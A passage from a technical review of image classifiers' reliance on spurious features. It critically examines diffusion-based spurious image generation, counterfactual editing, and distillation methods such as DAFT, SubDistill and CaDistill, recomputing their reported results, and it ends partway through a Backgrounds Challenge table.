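$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y))}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}},$$

where $\alpha_t$ describes how much of the original signal remains, and then to decode $\hat z_0$ and give the resulting image to the robust network. This estimate depends on $\theta$, so a gradient could reach the generator. At high noise levels, though, it would be blurred and the robust features would mean little. MaungMaung and colleagues do not specify whether they did this, and their paper links to no code of its own. If the gradient also reached the images from the plain prompt, the similarity term would conflict with the prior preservation loss, which tries to keep those images as they were.

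### How much the loss contributes

MaungMaung and colleagues added the components one at a time and measured the spurious prediction rate, the share of generated images that a classifier assigns to the class. Each figure in the table is an average over six classes, with 75 images per class and four classifiers.

| Fine-tuning method | Average spurious prediction rate |
|---|---|
| DreamBooth | 69.06% |
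| DreamBooth with trainable text encoder | 91.17% |
| The same with similarity loss, $\kappa = 0.5$ | 83.61% |
| The same with similarity loss, $\kappa = 0.8$ | 93.83% |
| The same with similarity loss, $\kappa = 1$ | 88.25% |

Training the text encoder raises the rate by 22 points. The similarity loss raises it by a further 2.7 points at $\kappa = 0.8$ but lowers it by 7.6 and 2.9 points at the other two settings. MaungMaung and colleagues write that the loss increased the rate further, which is true only for $\kappa = 0.8$.

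They report no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much the rate would vary by chance. The rate falls, rises and falls again as $\kappa$ increases, which looks more like random variation than a response to the loss, and the printed formula predicts no response. Picking the best of three settings also makes a lucky result more likely.

The effect of $\kappa = 0.8$ may come from a single class. MaungMaung and colleagues report that this setting produced better spurious images for freight cars, gondolas and koalas, and $\kappa = 1$ for the other three classes. If "better" means a higher rate, gondolas and freight cars can't have improved much, because their rates at $\kappa = 1$ are already 100% and 97.7%. The two averages differ by a total of 33.5 points over the six classes, so koalas would have to account for at least 31 of them, rising from 63.3% to more than 94%.

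The paper's main results use $\kappa = 1$ and average 88.25%, so they come from a generator that did worse with the similarity loss than without it.

### Whether the images mislead all four classifiers

MaungMaung and colleagues began by observing that some Spurious ImageNet photographs mislead one classifier but not another. For example, one network labels some pictures "hummingbird" that another labels "sulphur butterfly". They claim that their generated images are consistently spurious across classifiers. The table compares the spurious prediction rates for the photographs (before the arrow) and the generated images (after it). The two ordinary ResNet-50s have the same architecture but different trained weights.

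| Class | ResNet-50, version 1 | ResNet-50, version 2 | Robust ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird | 60.0% → 90.7% | 37.3% → 60.0% | 93.3% → 100% | 33.3% → 98.0% |
| Freight car | 73.3% → 94.7% | 89.3% → 100% | 98.7% → 100% | 82.7% → 96.0% |
| Fireboat | 66.7% → 81.3% | 68.0% → 85.3% | 64.0% → 82.7% | 45.3% → 80.0% |
| Gondola | 49.3% → 100% | 73.3% → 100% | 98.7% → 100% | 50.7% → 100% |
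| Flagpole | 94.7% → 100% | 97.3% → 98.7% | 100% → 98.7% | 97.3% → 98.7% |
| Koala | 48.0% → 52.0% | 50.7% → 56.0% | 48.0% → 66.7% | 38.7% → 78.7% |

The generated images have the higher rate in 23 of the 24 comparisons. (The figure of 98.0% for hummingbirds cannot be exact, since 73 of 75 images is 97.3% and 74 is 98.7%, but the error is too small to matter here.)

Separate rates do not show whether the classifiers fail on the same images. If two classifiers are each wrong on half of the images, they may share all of their errors or none. The rates do, however, limit the share $J$ of images that mislead all four. If $r_1, \dots, r_4$ are the separate rates as fractions, then

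$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{4} r_i - 3\Big) \;\le\; J \;\le\; \min_i r_i .$$

The upper limit holds because an image that misleads all four must mislead the classifier with the lowest rate. For the lower limit, take the generated hummingbird images. They fail to mislead the four classifiers in 9.33%, 40%, 0% and 2% of cases. Even if these failures never overlap, they affect only 51.33% of the images, so at least 48.67% mislead all four. Among the photographs, at most 33.33% can do so, because the vision transformer is wrong on no more than that. The limits for all six classes are:

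| Class | Photographs that mislead all four | Generated images that mislead all four |
|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird | 0–33.3% | 48.7–60.0% |
| Freight car | 44.0–73.3% | 90.7–94.7% |
| Fireboat | 0–45.3% | 29.3–80.0% |
| Gondola | 0–49.3% | 100% |
| Flagpole | 89.3–94.7% | 96.0–98.7% |
| Koala | 0–38.7% | 0–52.0% |

The claim therefore holds for hummingbirds, freight cars, gondolas and flagpoles, though for flagpoles the difference may be as small as one image (at least 72 of 75, against at most 71). For fireboats and koalas the ranges overlap, so the published figures are not enough to tell whether it holds. The four classifiers' rates for koalas are further apart on the generated images than on the photographs.

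The comparison also favours the generator. MaungMaung and colleagues chose the six reference images because they misled the same four classifiers that were later used to evaluate the results. Most of the photographs in the comparison were not selected this way. A fairer comparison would use classifiers that were not used to choose the references.

This selection cannot explain the whole difference, because standard DreamBooth used the same references and reached only 69.06%, almost exactly the photographs' average of 69.11%. But a generator with a trainable text encoder may copy the references more closely. Near-copies would have a high spurious prediction rate but add little to the dataset. MaungMaung and colleagues acknowledge that DreamBooth can overfit, but they do not report how much the 75 images differ from the six references or from one another.

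The generated images may also contain the class object. Two people checked that it was absent from every photograph in Spurious ImageNet. MaungMaung and colleagues looked through their generated images and mention visual artefacts, but they don't report checking for class objects. A generated flag may well hang from a pole, and a generated canal may contain a gondola. In such images the prediction would be correct, and the rate would overstate the classifier's reliance on the spurious feature.

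### Context, colour and naturalness

The generator has difficulty placing the spurious feature in a new scene. MaungMaung and colleagues prompted it for the "[V] flower" on a beach, on Mount Fuji, in a garden and in a market. The images that all the classifiers labelled "hummingbird" had blurred backgrounds. When the new scene was clearly visible, at most one classifier gave that label. MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that training the text encoder causes this. If so, the component that raised the rate most also makes the generator less useful for producing varied test images. The classifiers may also need more than the flower to predict "hummingbird", for example a blurred background like those in close-up photographs of birds.

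They also altered individual images to see what the prediction depends on. A classifier labelled a red flower "hummingbird" with 52% confidence. When they changed the flower's colour, the label changed to "pineapple" or "bee". The classifier labelled a red feeder "hummingbird" with 93% confidence, but it labelled a backpack in the style of the red flower "backpack" with 95% confidence. In these examples, colour matters but is not enough by itself. However, ImageNet has a class for backpacks but none for feeders, so the classifier could label the backpack correctly but not an empty feeder. A few images are also weak evidence of how the classifier treats colour in general.

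Many of the generated images look artificial. Ten people rated a mix of real and generated images for naturalness on a scale from 1 to 5. About 41% of the ratings for generated images were in the two lowest categories ("very unnatural" and "unnatural"), compared with 6% for real ones. The top rating went to 20% of the generated images and 46% of the real ones.

An automatic measure of image quality gave similar results. The score barely differed between the reference and generated images for hummingbirds (0.62 and 0.60), but it fell from 0.69 to 0.45 for gondolas, the class in which every classifier misclassified every generated image. A classifier may react to an artefact instead of the building or canal, and these experiments cannot determine which.

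### Optimising the image instead of the generator

MaungMaung and colleagues were the first to fine-tune Stable Diffusion for this purpose, but Neuhaus and colleagues had already adapted an earlier diffusion method to add a spurious feature to a picture without changing its overall structure. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2024) presents a more general technique that also makes clear how a classifier's gradient influences the generated image.

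The sampling procedure has no randomness after the first step, so the final image is a fixed function of the initial noise $z_T$ and the text vectors that guide each step. To generate an image that strongly activates a neuron, one can follow the gradient back through all the sampling steps to calculate how the activation changes with these inputs, then adjust them to increase it. The generator's weights stay the same.

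For a *neuron counterfactual*, the starting point is a real photograph $\hat x$ of the class. The procedure searches for an image $x$ that maximises

$$\phi_n(x) - w\,\big\|S \odot (x - \hat x)\big\|^2 ,$$

where $\phi_n$ is the activation of neuron $n$ and $S$ is a mask of the object. (The full objective has a second penalty of the same kind on the latent.) The penalty keeps the object largely as it was, so most of the change has to happen in the background. Replacing $\phi_n$ with $-\phi_n$ removes the feature instead.

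Augustin and colleagues tried this on neurons that Singla and Feizi's crowd workers had labelled spurious. One responds to sand in pictures of fiddler crabs, and another to dry grass in pictures of prairie chickens. The table gives the classifier's confidence in the correct class for four photographs before and after Singla and Feizi's feature attack, which changes pixels directly to raise the neuron's activation.

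| Photograph | Original | Feature added | Feature removed | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiddler crab, first | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Fiddler crab, second | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Prairie chicken, first | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| Prairie chicken, second | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

Removing the sand nearly eliminates the classifier's confidence, even though the crab remains. The feature attack activates the neurons even more strongly but lowers the confidence in three of the four pictures. Augustin and colleagues attribute this drop to the attack's unrealistic patterns, which make it a poor way to judge how sand in a photograph affects the classifier.

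They read the results as a strong sign that both features are harmful. But these pictures all contain the class object, so they show only that the classifier relies on the feature when the object is present. To test whether a feature is harmful, Augustin and colleagues started from pictures of other classes and increased the contribution $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ of a spurious neural PCA component. Increasing the component for jets of water raised the confidence in "fireboat" from 0.00 to 0.97 on a picture of a grey whale, and from 0.22 to 0.99 on a pirate ship. Increasing the water component of "great white shark" raised the confidence in that class from 0.02 to 0.29 on a fireboat and from 0.09 to 0.41 on an alligator. The original objects stayed visible and no shark appeared. These are selected examples, and Augustin and colleagues report no success rate.

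*DiG-IN* measures eight neurons more systematically, calculating for each how much of the activation in the counterfactual images lies outside the object. The share is between 0.77 and 0.86 for the four neurons labelled spurious and between 0.31 and 0.50 for the four labelled core. The penalty on changing the object inflates all of these figures, because it means that even a core neuron can be activated further only through the background. The clear gap between the two groups still supports the workers' labels.

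The same technique can generate images that maximise the disagreement between two classifiers. A zero-shot CLIP model, which compares images with written class names, classified some generated images of waffles without a waffle iron as "waffle iron" with full confidence, while a ConvNeXt-B gave that class a probability of 0.01 or less. Augustin and colleagues then found two real photographs of waffles on which the classifiers also disagreed. CLIP gave "waffle iron" a probability of 1.00 for both, while the ConvNeXt-B gave it 0.18 and 0.02. In another example, a ConvNeXt-B labelled empty wine glasses "goblet" and a vision transformer labelled them "red wine".

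A generator can produce images that mislead one classifier or several, depending on its objective. MaungMaung and colleagues report high agreement for four classes, which shows that shared cues exist, but they selected their references for agreement and would otherwise have found less. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* used generated changes to portraits to compare two accurate classifiers that detect eyeglasses, and found that SWAG relied on spurious features more than a ResNet did.

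### Training a classifier on generated images

MaungMaung and colleagues suggest that their images could help to train a more robust classifier, but they did not try it. One obstacle is that an empty feeder has no correct label in ImageNet. One could instead penalise only the wrong answer, for instance with the loss

$$-\log\big(1 - p_k(x)\big),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of "hummingbird". The loss is about 2.3 when that probability is 0.9 and about 0.1 when it is 0.1, whatever the classifier thinks of the other 999 classes.

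The classifier might also learn to recognise generated images. If every artificial picture of a feeder counts as "not a hummingbird", it can lower the loss by detecting artefacts and still rely on feeders in real photographs. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) describes an earlier method that trains on generated images first and real ones afterwards, to avoid learning such artefacts from a mixture. Real photographs from Spurious ImageNet, excluding the six references, would be a suitable test of whether the classifier still relies on feeders.

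*DDB* (Diffusion Driven Balancing; Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) avoids the labelling problem by keeping an object in every image. It replaces the original object and leaves the background alone. For example, it turns a photograph of a land bird in a forest into an image of a water bird in the same forest, correctly labelled "waterbird". The method starts from an ordinary classifier and does not use a robust one.

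*DDB* first learns a text token for each class from 20 to 40 images, so that the generator can draw the right kind of bird. According to its supplement, these images come from minority groups, such as water birds on land, so that the token does not also reproduce the usual background. The method then selects the training images on which the ordinary classifier has the lowest loss, since these mostly show the usual pairing of object and background. A segmentation model marks the object, and Stable Diffusion redraws only that region.

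The next step removes failed images. Let $x$ be the original from class $i$ and $x'$ the new image, meant to show class $i'$. The new image must have a lower probability for class $i$ than that class's training images have on average. It must also exceed a threshold for

$$\rho = \sum_{j} M_j\,(x'_j - x_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_{i'}\big(x + a(x'-x)\big)}{\partial x_j}\,da ,$$

where $M$ is the mask of the redrawn region and $f_{i'}$ is the ordinary classifier's score for the new class. The sum attributes the change in the score to individual pixels. Without the mask, it would equal the whole change, $f_{i'}(x') - f_{i'}(x)$. But if the background is unchanged, then $x'_j = x_j$ outside the mask and those terms are zero anyway. The test therefore reduces to asking how much the score for the new class has risen.

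The filter could discard some of the most useful images. If the classifier relies almost entirely on the background, even a well-drawn water bird in a forest will not raise its "waterbird" score much. Still, removing the filter lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.0% to 91.28% on Waterbirds, from 85.8% to 81.7% on CelebA, and from 81.2% to 80.6% on MetaShift.

Finally, Parast and colleagues retrain the classifier on real and generated images together:

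$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{train}} + \gamma_1 L_{\text{gen},1} + \gamma_2 L_{\text{gen},2} .$$

The last two terms are the classification losses on the generated images of the two classes, with weights $\gamma$.

Two methods from 2026 generate images differently. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, keep the object and redraw the background, making four versions of each training image. They then train the classifier's feature extractor with a contrastive loss. For the projected features $z_m$ of one version and $z_p$ of another version of the same image, it is

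$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_m, z_p)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{n \ne m}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_m, z_n)/\tau\big)} ,$$

where sim is the cosine similarity, the sum runs over the other images in the batch, and $\tau$ is a constant (0.2 in their experiments). The loss is low when a bird has similar features in front of a lake and a mountain, and different features from other images. Like the loss of MaungMaung and colleagues, it uses cosine similarity, but it compares features of the network in training, so its gradient reaches the classifier directly.

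Luo and colleagues do not need to know what the spurious feature is. They group each class's images into clusters of similar pictures, learn a text token for each cluster, and generate more images for the small ones. If a class had one cluster of 900 images and another of 100, the smaller cluster would get 90% of the new images. They also generate a balanced set for retraining the final layer. A cluster may reflect pose or lighting instead of a spurious feature, as they point out, so part of this effort may be wasted.

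The table gives the worst-group accuracy that each research team reports for its own method. The first two rows are from the comparison by Parast and colleagues.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.6% | 42.2% | 67.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |
| Parast and colleagues | 93.0% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| Yadav and colleagues | 92.5% | – | 81.7% |
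| Luo and colleagues | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

Generated images clearly improve on ordinary training, but they improve on last-layer retraining only on MetaShift, by 6 to 9 points. Park and colleagues report much higher MetaShift accuracies for both ordinary training and last-layer retraining, so their version of the task was evidently easier. On CelebA, Parast and colleagues' method also lowers average accuracy from 96.0% to 87.3%.

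The methods need different information. Last-layer retraining uses cue labels for the held-out images, Parast and colleagues use them to tune their settings, and Yadav and colleagues use them throughout. Luo and colleagues use none, which makes their lower figures more impressive. In their comparison, the best earlier methods without such labels reached 88.7% on Waterbirds, 78.0% on CelebA and 73.5% on MetaShift.

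Parast and colleagues' Waterbirds result is less certain than its reported standard deviation of 0.1 points suggests, because they repeated only the retraining, not the image generation. The result also depends on how many images they used to learn the text tokens. Worst-group accuracy was 93% with 30 images but between 89.9% and 90.5% with 10, 20 or 40. Yadav and colleagues list the same method at 88.37% on Waterbirds and 78.2% on MetaShift, both well below the original figures.

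In the paper's ablation on Waterbirds, removing the contrastive similarity loss but keeping the generated images lowered worst-group accuracy from 92.5% to 89.6%. Removing the two warm-up epochs, in which all groups count equally, lowered it by about 4.8%, so the training schedule mattered at least as much as the similarity loss.

All of these tasks have two or a few classes and a known kind of cue, and none of the three methods uses a robust classifier's features. Extending them to ImageNet would require choosing what to generate for each of its 1,000 classes. Clustering the hummingbird pictures could lead to more images of hummingbirds without feeders, but not to images of feeders without hummingbirds. Replacing the object could produce these, for instance by turning a hummingbird at a feeder into a bee. The neural PCA components of a robust network could help select photographs for this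 replacement, but none of these studies tried that. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders (2026)* also generates altered images as training data for correcting a model, and uses learned, separable concepts to decide what to change.

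## Training a student from robust and shortcut-prone teachers

Unlike methods that generate new images, distillation keeps the training images and changes the answers that the classifier learns to give. A student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a trained teacher network. Researchers first used distillation to compress large networks into small ones. If a teacher relied mainly on core features, its student might learn to do the same, without anyone having to label features or draw masks.

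The student usually learns from softened probabilities. If the teacher's logits for an image are $t_1, \dots, t_C$, its softened probability for class $k$ is

$$q_k = \frac{\exp(t_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(t_j/\tau)},$$

where a higher temperature $\tau$ makes the probabilities more equal. Suppose the logits are 6 for "hummingbird", 4 for "bee eater" and 1 for "bucket". With $\tau = 1$ the probabilities are 87.6%, 11.9% and 0.6%. With $\tau = 4$ they are 52.8%, 32.0% and 15.1%, so the student also learns that the picture looks more like a bee eater than a bucket. If $p$ is the student's softened distribution, the distillation loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p, q)$, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are equal.

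A teacher's outputs do not show which part of the image produced them. If every hummingbird in the training images sat at a feeder, a student could learn to recognise the feeder and still match the outputs of a teacher that recognises the bird.

### How DAFT works

DAFT, the method of Nasery and colleagues, builds a teacher with ordinary features and an adversarially trained final layer. Like last-layer retraining, it keeps the ordinary features and changes how the final layer combines them, but it uses an attack instead of balanced data. It has three steps:

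1. Train the teacher in the ordinary way. This gives a feature extractor $\phi_\theta$ and a final layer $W_{\text{std}}$.
2. Freeze the feature extractor and continue training only the final layer, now on perturbed images. This gives a second final layer, $W_{\text{adv}}$.
3. Train the student to match the teacher's softened probabilities. These come from $W_{\text{adv}}$ on images that it classifies correctly, and from $W_{\text{std}}$ on all others.

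The loss in the second step is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \ell\big(W^{\top}\phi_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big) \;+\; \alpha \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_W(x)\,\|\,p_W(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $p_W(x)$ is the vector of class probabilities that the final layer $W$ gives for image $x$. The first term is the usual adversarial loss, which depends only on the probability of the correct class. Suppose that probability is 0.9 and two wrong classes have 0.08 and 0.02. If an attack swaps the two small values, the classification loss stays the same. But the student learns from all three values, so it would learn from an unstable target. The second term penalises this swap, with a divergence of about 0.083.

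The switch in the third step is there because adversarial training lowers accuracy on the training distribution, so $W_{\text{adv}}$ gets some training images wrong.

DAFT's teacher is robust only in a limited sense. Its feature extractor is never adversarially trained, and Nasery and colleagues set the perturbation limit $\epsilon$ between 0.05 and 0.5, far below the limit of 3 for Singla and Feizi's robust network. Nasery and colleagues report accuracy on shifted data but not under attack. The attack also limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation. According to the trade-off theory of Moayeri and colleagues, training against attacks with this kind of limit can push a linear model towards spurious features.

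### Shoes and tops on coloured backgrounds

To test the idea behind the second step, Nasery and colleagues trained small networks to tell shoes from tops in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. They placed the tops on reddish backgrounds and the shoes on greenish ones. In the shifted test images, colour was unrelated to class. They counted how many of each network's 32 penultimate-layer features correlated strongly with shape.

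| Training | Features that track shape | Accuracy, colours as in training | Accuracy, colours unrelated to class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 of 32 | 99.9% | 60% |
| Adversarial, whole network | 8 of 32 | 98.3% | 58% |
| Ordinary, then adversarial for the last layer | same features as ordinary | 99.5% | 64% |

Full adversarial training produced four times as many shape features but did not improve accuracy on the shifted images. Nasery and colleagues suggest that these features were less useful for classification, since their average correlation with shape was about 0.75, compared with 0.8 for the ordinary network's shape features. Changing only the final layer's weights on the ordinary network's features worked better than training new features.

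All three networks used shape to some extent. The colour ranges of the two classes overlap slightly, and if the colours are evenly spread, about 7% of each class falls in the overlap. A classifier that used only colour could then classify at most about 97% of the images correctly, and all three networks did better than that.

The improvement is small. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so a network with 64% still relies mostly on colour. The task also suits the method, because the attack mainly changes colour, which pushes the final layer to use colour less. The attack would do little to reduce reliance on a robust cue such as a bird feeder.

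### Separating the teacher's size from its robustness

The main experiments use five image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, drawings and clip art, or different camera locations. The networks train on all but one domain and are tested on the one left out. The teacher is always a ResNet-152, which is larger than most of the students. The table gives average accuracy over the five datasets.

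| Student | Ordinary training | Full adversarial training | Plain distillation | DAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 56.2% | – | 60.9% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-34 | 58.2% | 57.4% | 62.3% | 64.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 62.6% | 61.4% | 64.5% | 66.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 64.3% | 61.2% | 65.3% | 67.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 65.7% | 65.6% | 67.8% | 68.3% |

(The missing entry depends on a figure of 56.5% for the TerraIncognita collection, which looks like a misprint. It is about 16 points above ordinary training, and well above every larger network with full adversarial training.)

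DAFT improves the ResNet-50 by 4.3 points over ordinary training. Plain distillation from the same large teacher accounts for 1.9 of these points, so DAFT's changes to the teacher account for at most 2.4. For the ResNet-18, plain distillation accounts for 4.7 of the 6.3 points.

An ablation on three of the collections breaks the gain down further. The ResNet-50 averages about 75.2% with ordinary training, 76.7% with plain distillation and 78.5% with a teacher that always uses the adversarially trained layer. Letting the teacher switch to the ordinary layer raises the average to 79.4%. The robust final layer therefore adds about 1.8 points over plain distillation, and the switch adds about 0.9 more.

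In the last row of the main table, the teacher and student are the same size. Plain distillation still adds 2.1 points, so part of its benefit comes from learning soft targets rather than from a larger teacher. DAFT adds only 0.5 points more, and this difference is not statistically significant on any of the five collections, whereas for the ResNet-50 it is significant on all five.

The gains from distillation and from a robust last layer also overlap. On the same three collections, adversarial training of the last layer raises the ResNet-152 itself from 78.4% to 79.9%, but plain distillation into another ResNet-152 reaches 80.2%. A robust last layer therefore seems most useful when a smaller network learns from it.

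None of this measures reliance on a particular spurious cue. Switching from photographs to drawings changes texture, colour, outline and background together. A student could also improve by learning better core features while relying on the background as much as before.

### Accurate teachers with misled students

In *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026) tested this problem directly, using a cue that the teacher had never seen. They extracted small student networks from large ImageNet classifiers to distinguish only five kinds of wading bird, including flamingos and spoonbills. A handwritten digit in one corner of each training image matched the class, with a 0 for every spoonbill and a 1 for every flamingo, but the digits in the test images were random.

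The teachers are pretrained networks without adversarial training. They classify over 97% of the test images correctly even when every image contains random digits. The table compares students that learn only from the teacher's outputs with students trained by SubDistill, which also matches the teacher's internal activations. Each cell gives accuracy with digits on none, half and all of the images. Guessing would give 20%.

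| Teacher → student | Outputs only | SubDistill |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 → smaller ResNet-18 | 90.8 / 83.9 / 45.6% | 93.6 / 91.7 / 86.4% |
| WideResNet-101 → MobileNetV4 | 90.0 / 62.7 / 32.0% | 96.8 / 92.7 / 66.9% |
| ViT-B/16 → EfficientFormerV2 | 91.9 / 72.7 / 24.0% | 96.4 / 92.1 / 58.3% |

A student can depend on a cue even when its teacher does not. If every training image has a digit on it, the student can use the digit to predict the teacher's most likely class without using any features of the bird.

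SubDistill gives the student more to reproduce. At each of four layers, it finds the subspace $U$ of the teacher's activations $a_T$ that matters most for the five classes. It then minimises

$$\big\|V(a_S - \mu_S) - U^{\top}(a_T - \mu_T)\big\|^2,$$

where $a_S$ is the student's activation vector, $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$ are average activations, and $V$ is a learned rotation. Two flamingos have the same digit, but their postures differ and so do the teacher's activations. The digit alone cannot reproduce these differences, which probably explains why the student learns more about the bird.

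Matching internal layers is not enough by itself, since three other methods that do this reached only 24% to 31% for the two larger teachers when every image had a digit. Chormai and colleagues attribute SubDistill's advantage to closer alignment between teacher and student. They chose the strength of the internal loss using validation images with random digits, which someone who did not know about the cue would not have.

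### Specialist teachers for medical images

A similar test uses medical images with cues that resemble scanner noise or hospital markings. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025), Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh trained a teacher on 20% of the data, chosen to exclude the cue. The student trained on the remaining images, in which the cue was correlated with the disease. Neither network was trained adversarially.

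Boland and colleagues attached a small linear classifier, or probe, to each of several internal layers. The student's loss adds the differences between matching probes to its classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \sum_i \alpha_i\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_i^{S}\,\|\,q_i^{T}\big),$$

where $p_i^S$ and $q_i^T$ are the probabilities from the student's and the teacher's probes at layer $i$. The reason for matching early layers is that some cues already influence the network there. A network trained on X-rays with artificial noise was overconfident from its earliest layers, whereas one trained with small squares became overconfident only in later ones.

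The main measure is the gap in sensitivity between cases where the cue matches the training pattern and cases where it does not. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients that the network identifies. The table gives this gap for detecting a collapsed lung in chest X-rays when the cue was perfectly correlated with the disease in training.

| Training | Noise | Square, fixed place | Square, varying place |
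|---|---|---|---|
| Images without the cue | 0.131 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| Ordinary, with the cue | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.991 |
| Specialist teacher, final output only | 0.831 | 0.662 | 0.424 |
| Specialist teacher, internal layers too | 0.377 | 0.079 | 0.035 |
| ImageNet teacher, internal layers too | 0.285 | 0.239 | 0.115 |
| No teacher, penalty on internal confidence | 0.351 | 0.109 | 0.140 |

As in the wading-bird experiment, matching only the final output leaves much of the problem in place. The method in the last row uses no teacher and only pushes the probes' probabilities towards equality, yet for noise it reduces the gap as much as the specialist teacher does. Much of the improvement may therefore come from preventing early confidence rather than from the teacher's knowledge.

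Training with the specialist teacher improves the student's diagnosis. With the fixed square, the student's AUC for telling diseased patients from healthy ones was 0.747 with the specialist, compared with 0.660 with the ImageNet teacher and 0.677 with the confidence penalty.

Someone still has to select the clean images, which requires knowing what the cue looks like. A small number can be enough, since a skin-lesion teacher trained on just 56 images still reduced the gap substantially. On synthetic brain scans, where the cue was a subtle deformation rather than an obvious square and agreed with the disease label 65% of the time, the method reduced the gap but did not close it.

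### Repelling the student from an early checkpoint

In *Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer*, Raza, Tariq and Son (2026) avoid the need for clean data by using a copy of the teacher saved after 15% of training as a negative example. They assume that networks first learn simple cues, such as texture and background, and later replace them with more meaningful features.

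For an image $x$, let $h_{\text{early}}(x)$ and $h_{\text{final}}(x)$ be the penultimate features of the two teachers. A contrastive loss pulls the student's features towards $h_{\text{final}}(x)$ and away from $h_{\text{early}}(x)$, and also away from the final teacher's features for other images. A second loss uses the change during training,

$$\Delta h(x) = h_{\text{early}}(x) - h_{\text{final}}(x).$$

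From the average of $\Delta h\,\Delta h^{\top}$ over a batch, the method takes the four leading eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix $U$. It then penalises the student for having features in these directions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \max\big(0,\ \|U^{\top}\bar h_S(x_i)\| - 0.1\big),$$

where $B$ is the batch size and $\bar h_S$ is the student's feature vector scaled to length 1. The full objective adds both losses to ordinary classification and distillation.

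The second loss can penalise core features, because the matrix $\Delta h\,\Delta h^{\top}$ does not distinguish features that faded during training from features that grew. Suppose one feature responds to background texture and another to a wing, and the teacher's activations change from $(2, 0)$ to $(1, 3)$. The difference, $(1, -3)$, lies mostly along the wing feature. A student that copied the final teacher exactly would have a projection of 0.8 on this direction and a penalty of 0.7. A student with features $(3, 1)$, which responds mostly to the background, would have no penalty.

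A theorem in the paper excludes this case by assuming that the shortcut features change more than the others. The share of the teacher's features in the penalised directions fell from 0.25 at the early checkpoint to 0.13 at the end, which gives the assumption some support. But features can fade without being spurious, and a feeder that remains useful throughout training may not fade, in which case the method would pull the student towards it.

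The paper's "robust subspace" consists of the directions in which the final teacher's features vary most. The term does not refer to adversarial robustness, and no teacher had adversarial training. The student's average projection onto this subspace was 0.45, compared with 0.12 with ordinary distillation. Because the contrastive loss pulls the student towards the final teacher, the higher projection mainly confirms that the training worked as intended.

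The same is true of another diagnostic, the student's cosine similarity with $\Delta h$, which was −0.36 with the new method and about 0 with ordinary distillation. A negative value is what copying the final teacher would produce. If the two teachers' features had equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.7, an exact copy of the final teacher would score

$$-\sqrt{(1-0.7)/2} \approx -0.39,$$

whatever those features responded to.

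The method had the highest accuracy for 11 of 13 teacher-student pairs. Its largest gain over ordinary distillation on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, was 1.33 points (from 66.72% to 68.05%). The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. On images with an artificial texture style, one student's accuracy rose from 48.1% to 49.1%. On corrupted images, the method did best for three of the six pairs and worse than ordinary distillation for one. Noise, blur and changes of texture also affect the object, so these tests cannot show whether the student relies less on its surroundings.

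Raza and colleagues also compare their method with one that pulls the student towards an early checkpoint. The early-checkpoint method increased errors on corrupted images for five of the six pairs, which fits their account. However, an early checkpoint is also a less accurate teacher, so a student might do badly by copying it even if it contained no shortcuts.

### A diffusion model as teacher

*Canonical Latent Representations in Conditional Diffusion Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents CaDistill, a method that removes the surroundings before the student learns from the teacher. The teacher is a diffusion model pretrained, without adversarial training, to generate images of a requested class.

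The method starts from a training photograph, for example of a tench held by an angler, and converts it into one of the diffusion model's noisy intermediate states, $x_t$. It then looks for the directions in which a small step changes the model's internal features most while the requested class stays "tench". Xu and colleagues assume that these directions represent irrelevant details, and remove them:

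$$\tilde x_t = \big(I - V_k V_k^{\top}\big)\,x_t ,$$

where the columns of $V_k$ are the $k$ strongest directions. From $\tilde x_t$ the model generates a simplified picture, the canonical sample, in which the fish remains but much of the context is gone.

The student trains on all the original photographs, but the teacher supplies features only for these canonical samples, whose number is 10% of the training set. Let $Z$ and $\tilde Z$ be the student's features for a batch of photographs and for canonical samples of the same classes, and let $A$ be the teacher's features for those samples. The distillation loss is

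$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}} = \lambda\log\big(1-\mathrm{CKA}(Z, A)\big) + (1-\lambda)\log\big(1-\mathrm{CKA}(\tilde Z, A)\big).$$

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is high when two networks represent the same images in a batch as similar. Other terms pull each photograph's features towards canonical samples of its own class and away from those of other classes.

Xu and colleagues tested ResNet-50s on the Backgrounds Challenge, which uses the ImageNet-9 images. The last column of the table is the background gap (smaller is better).

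| Training | Background from same class | Background from random class | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.0% | 81.1% | 6.9 |
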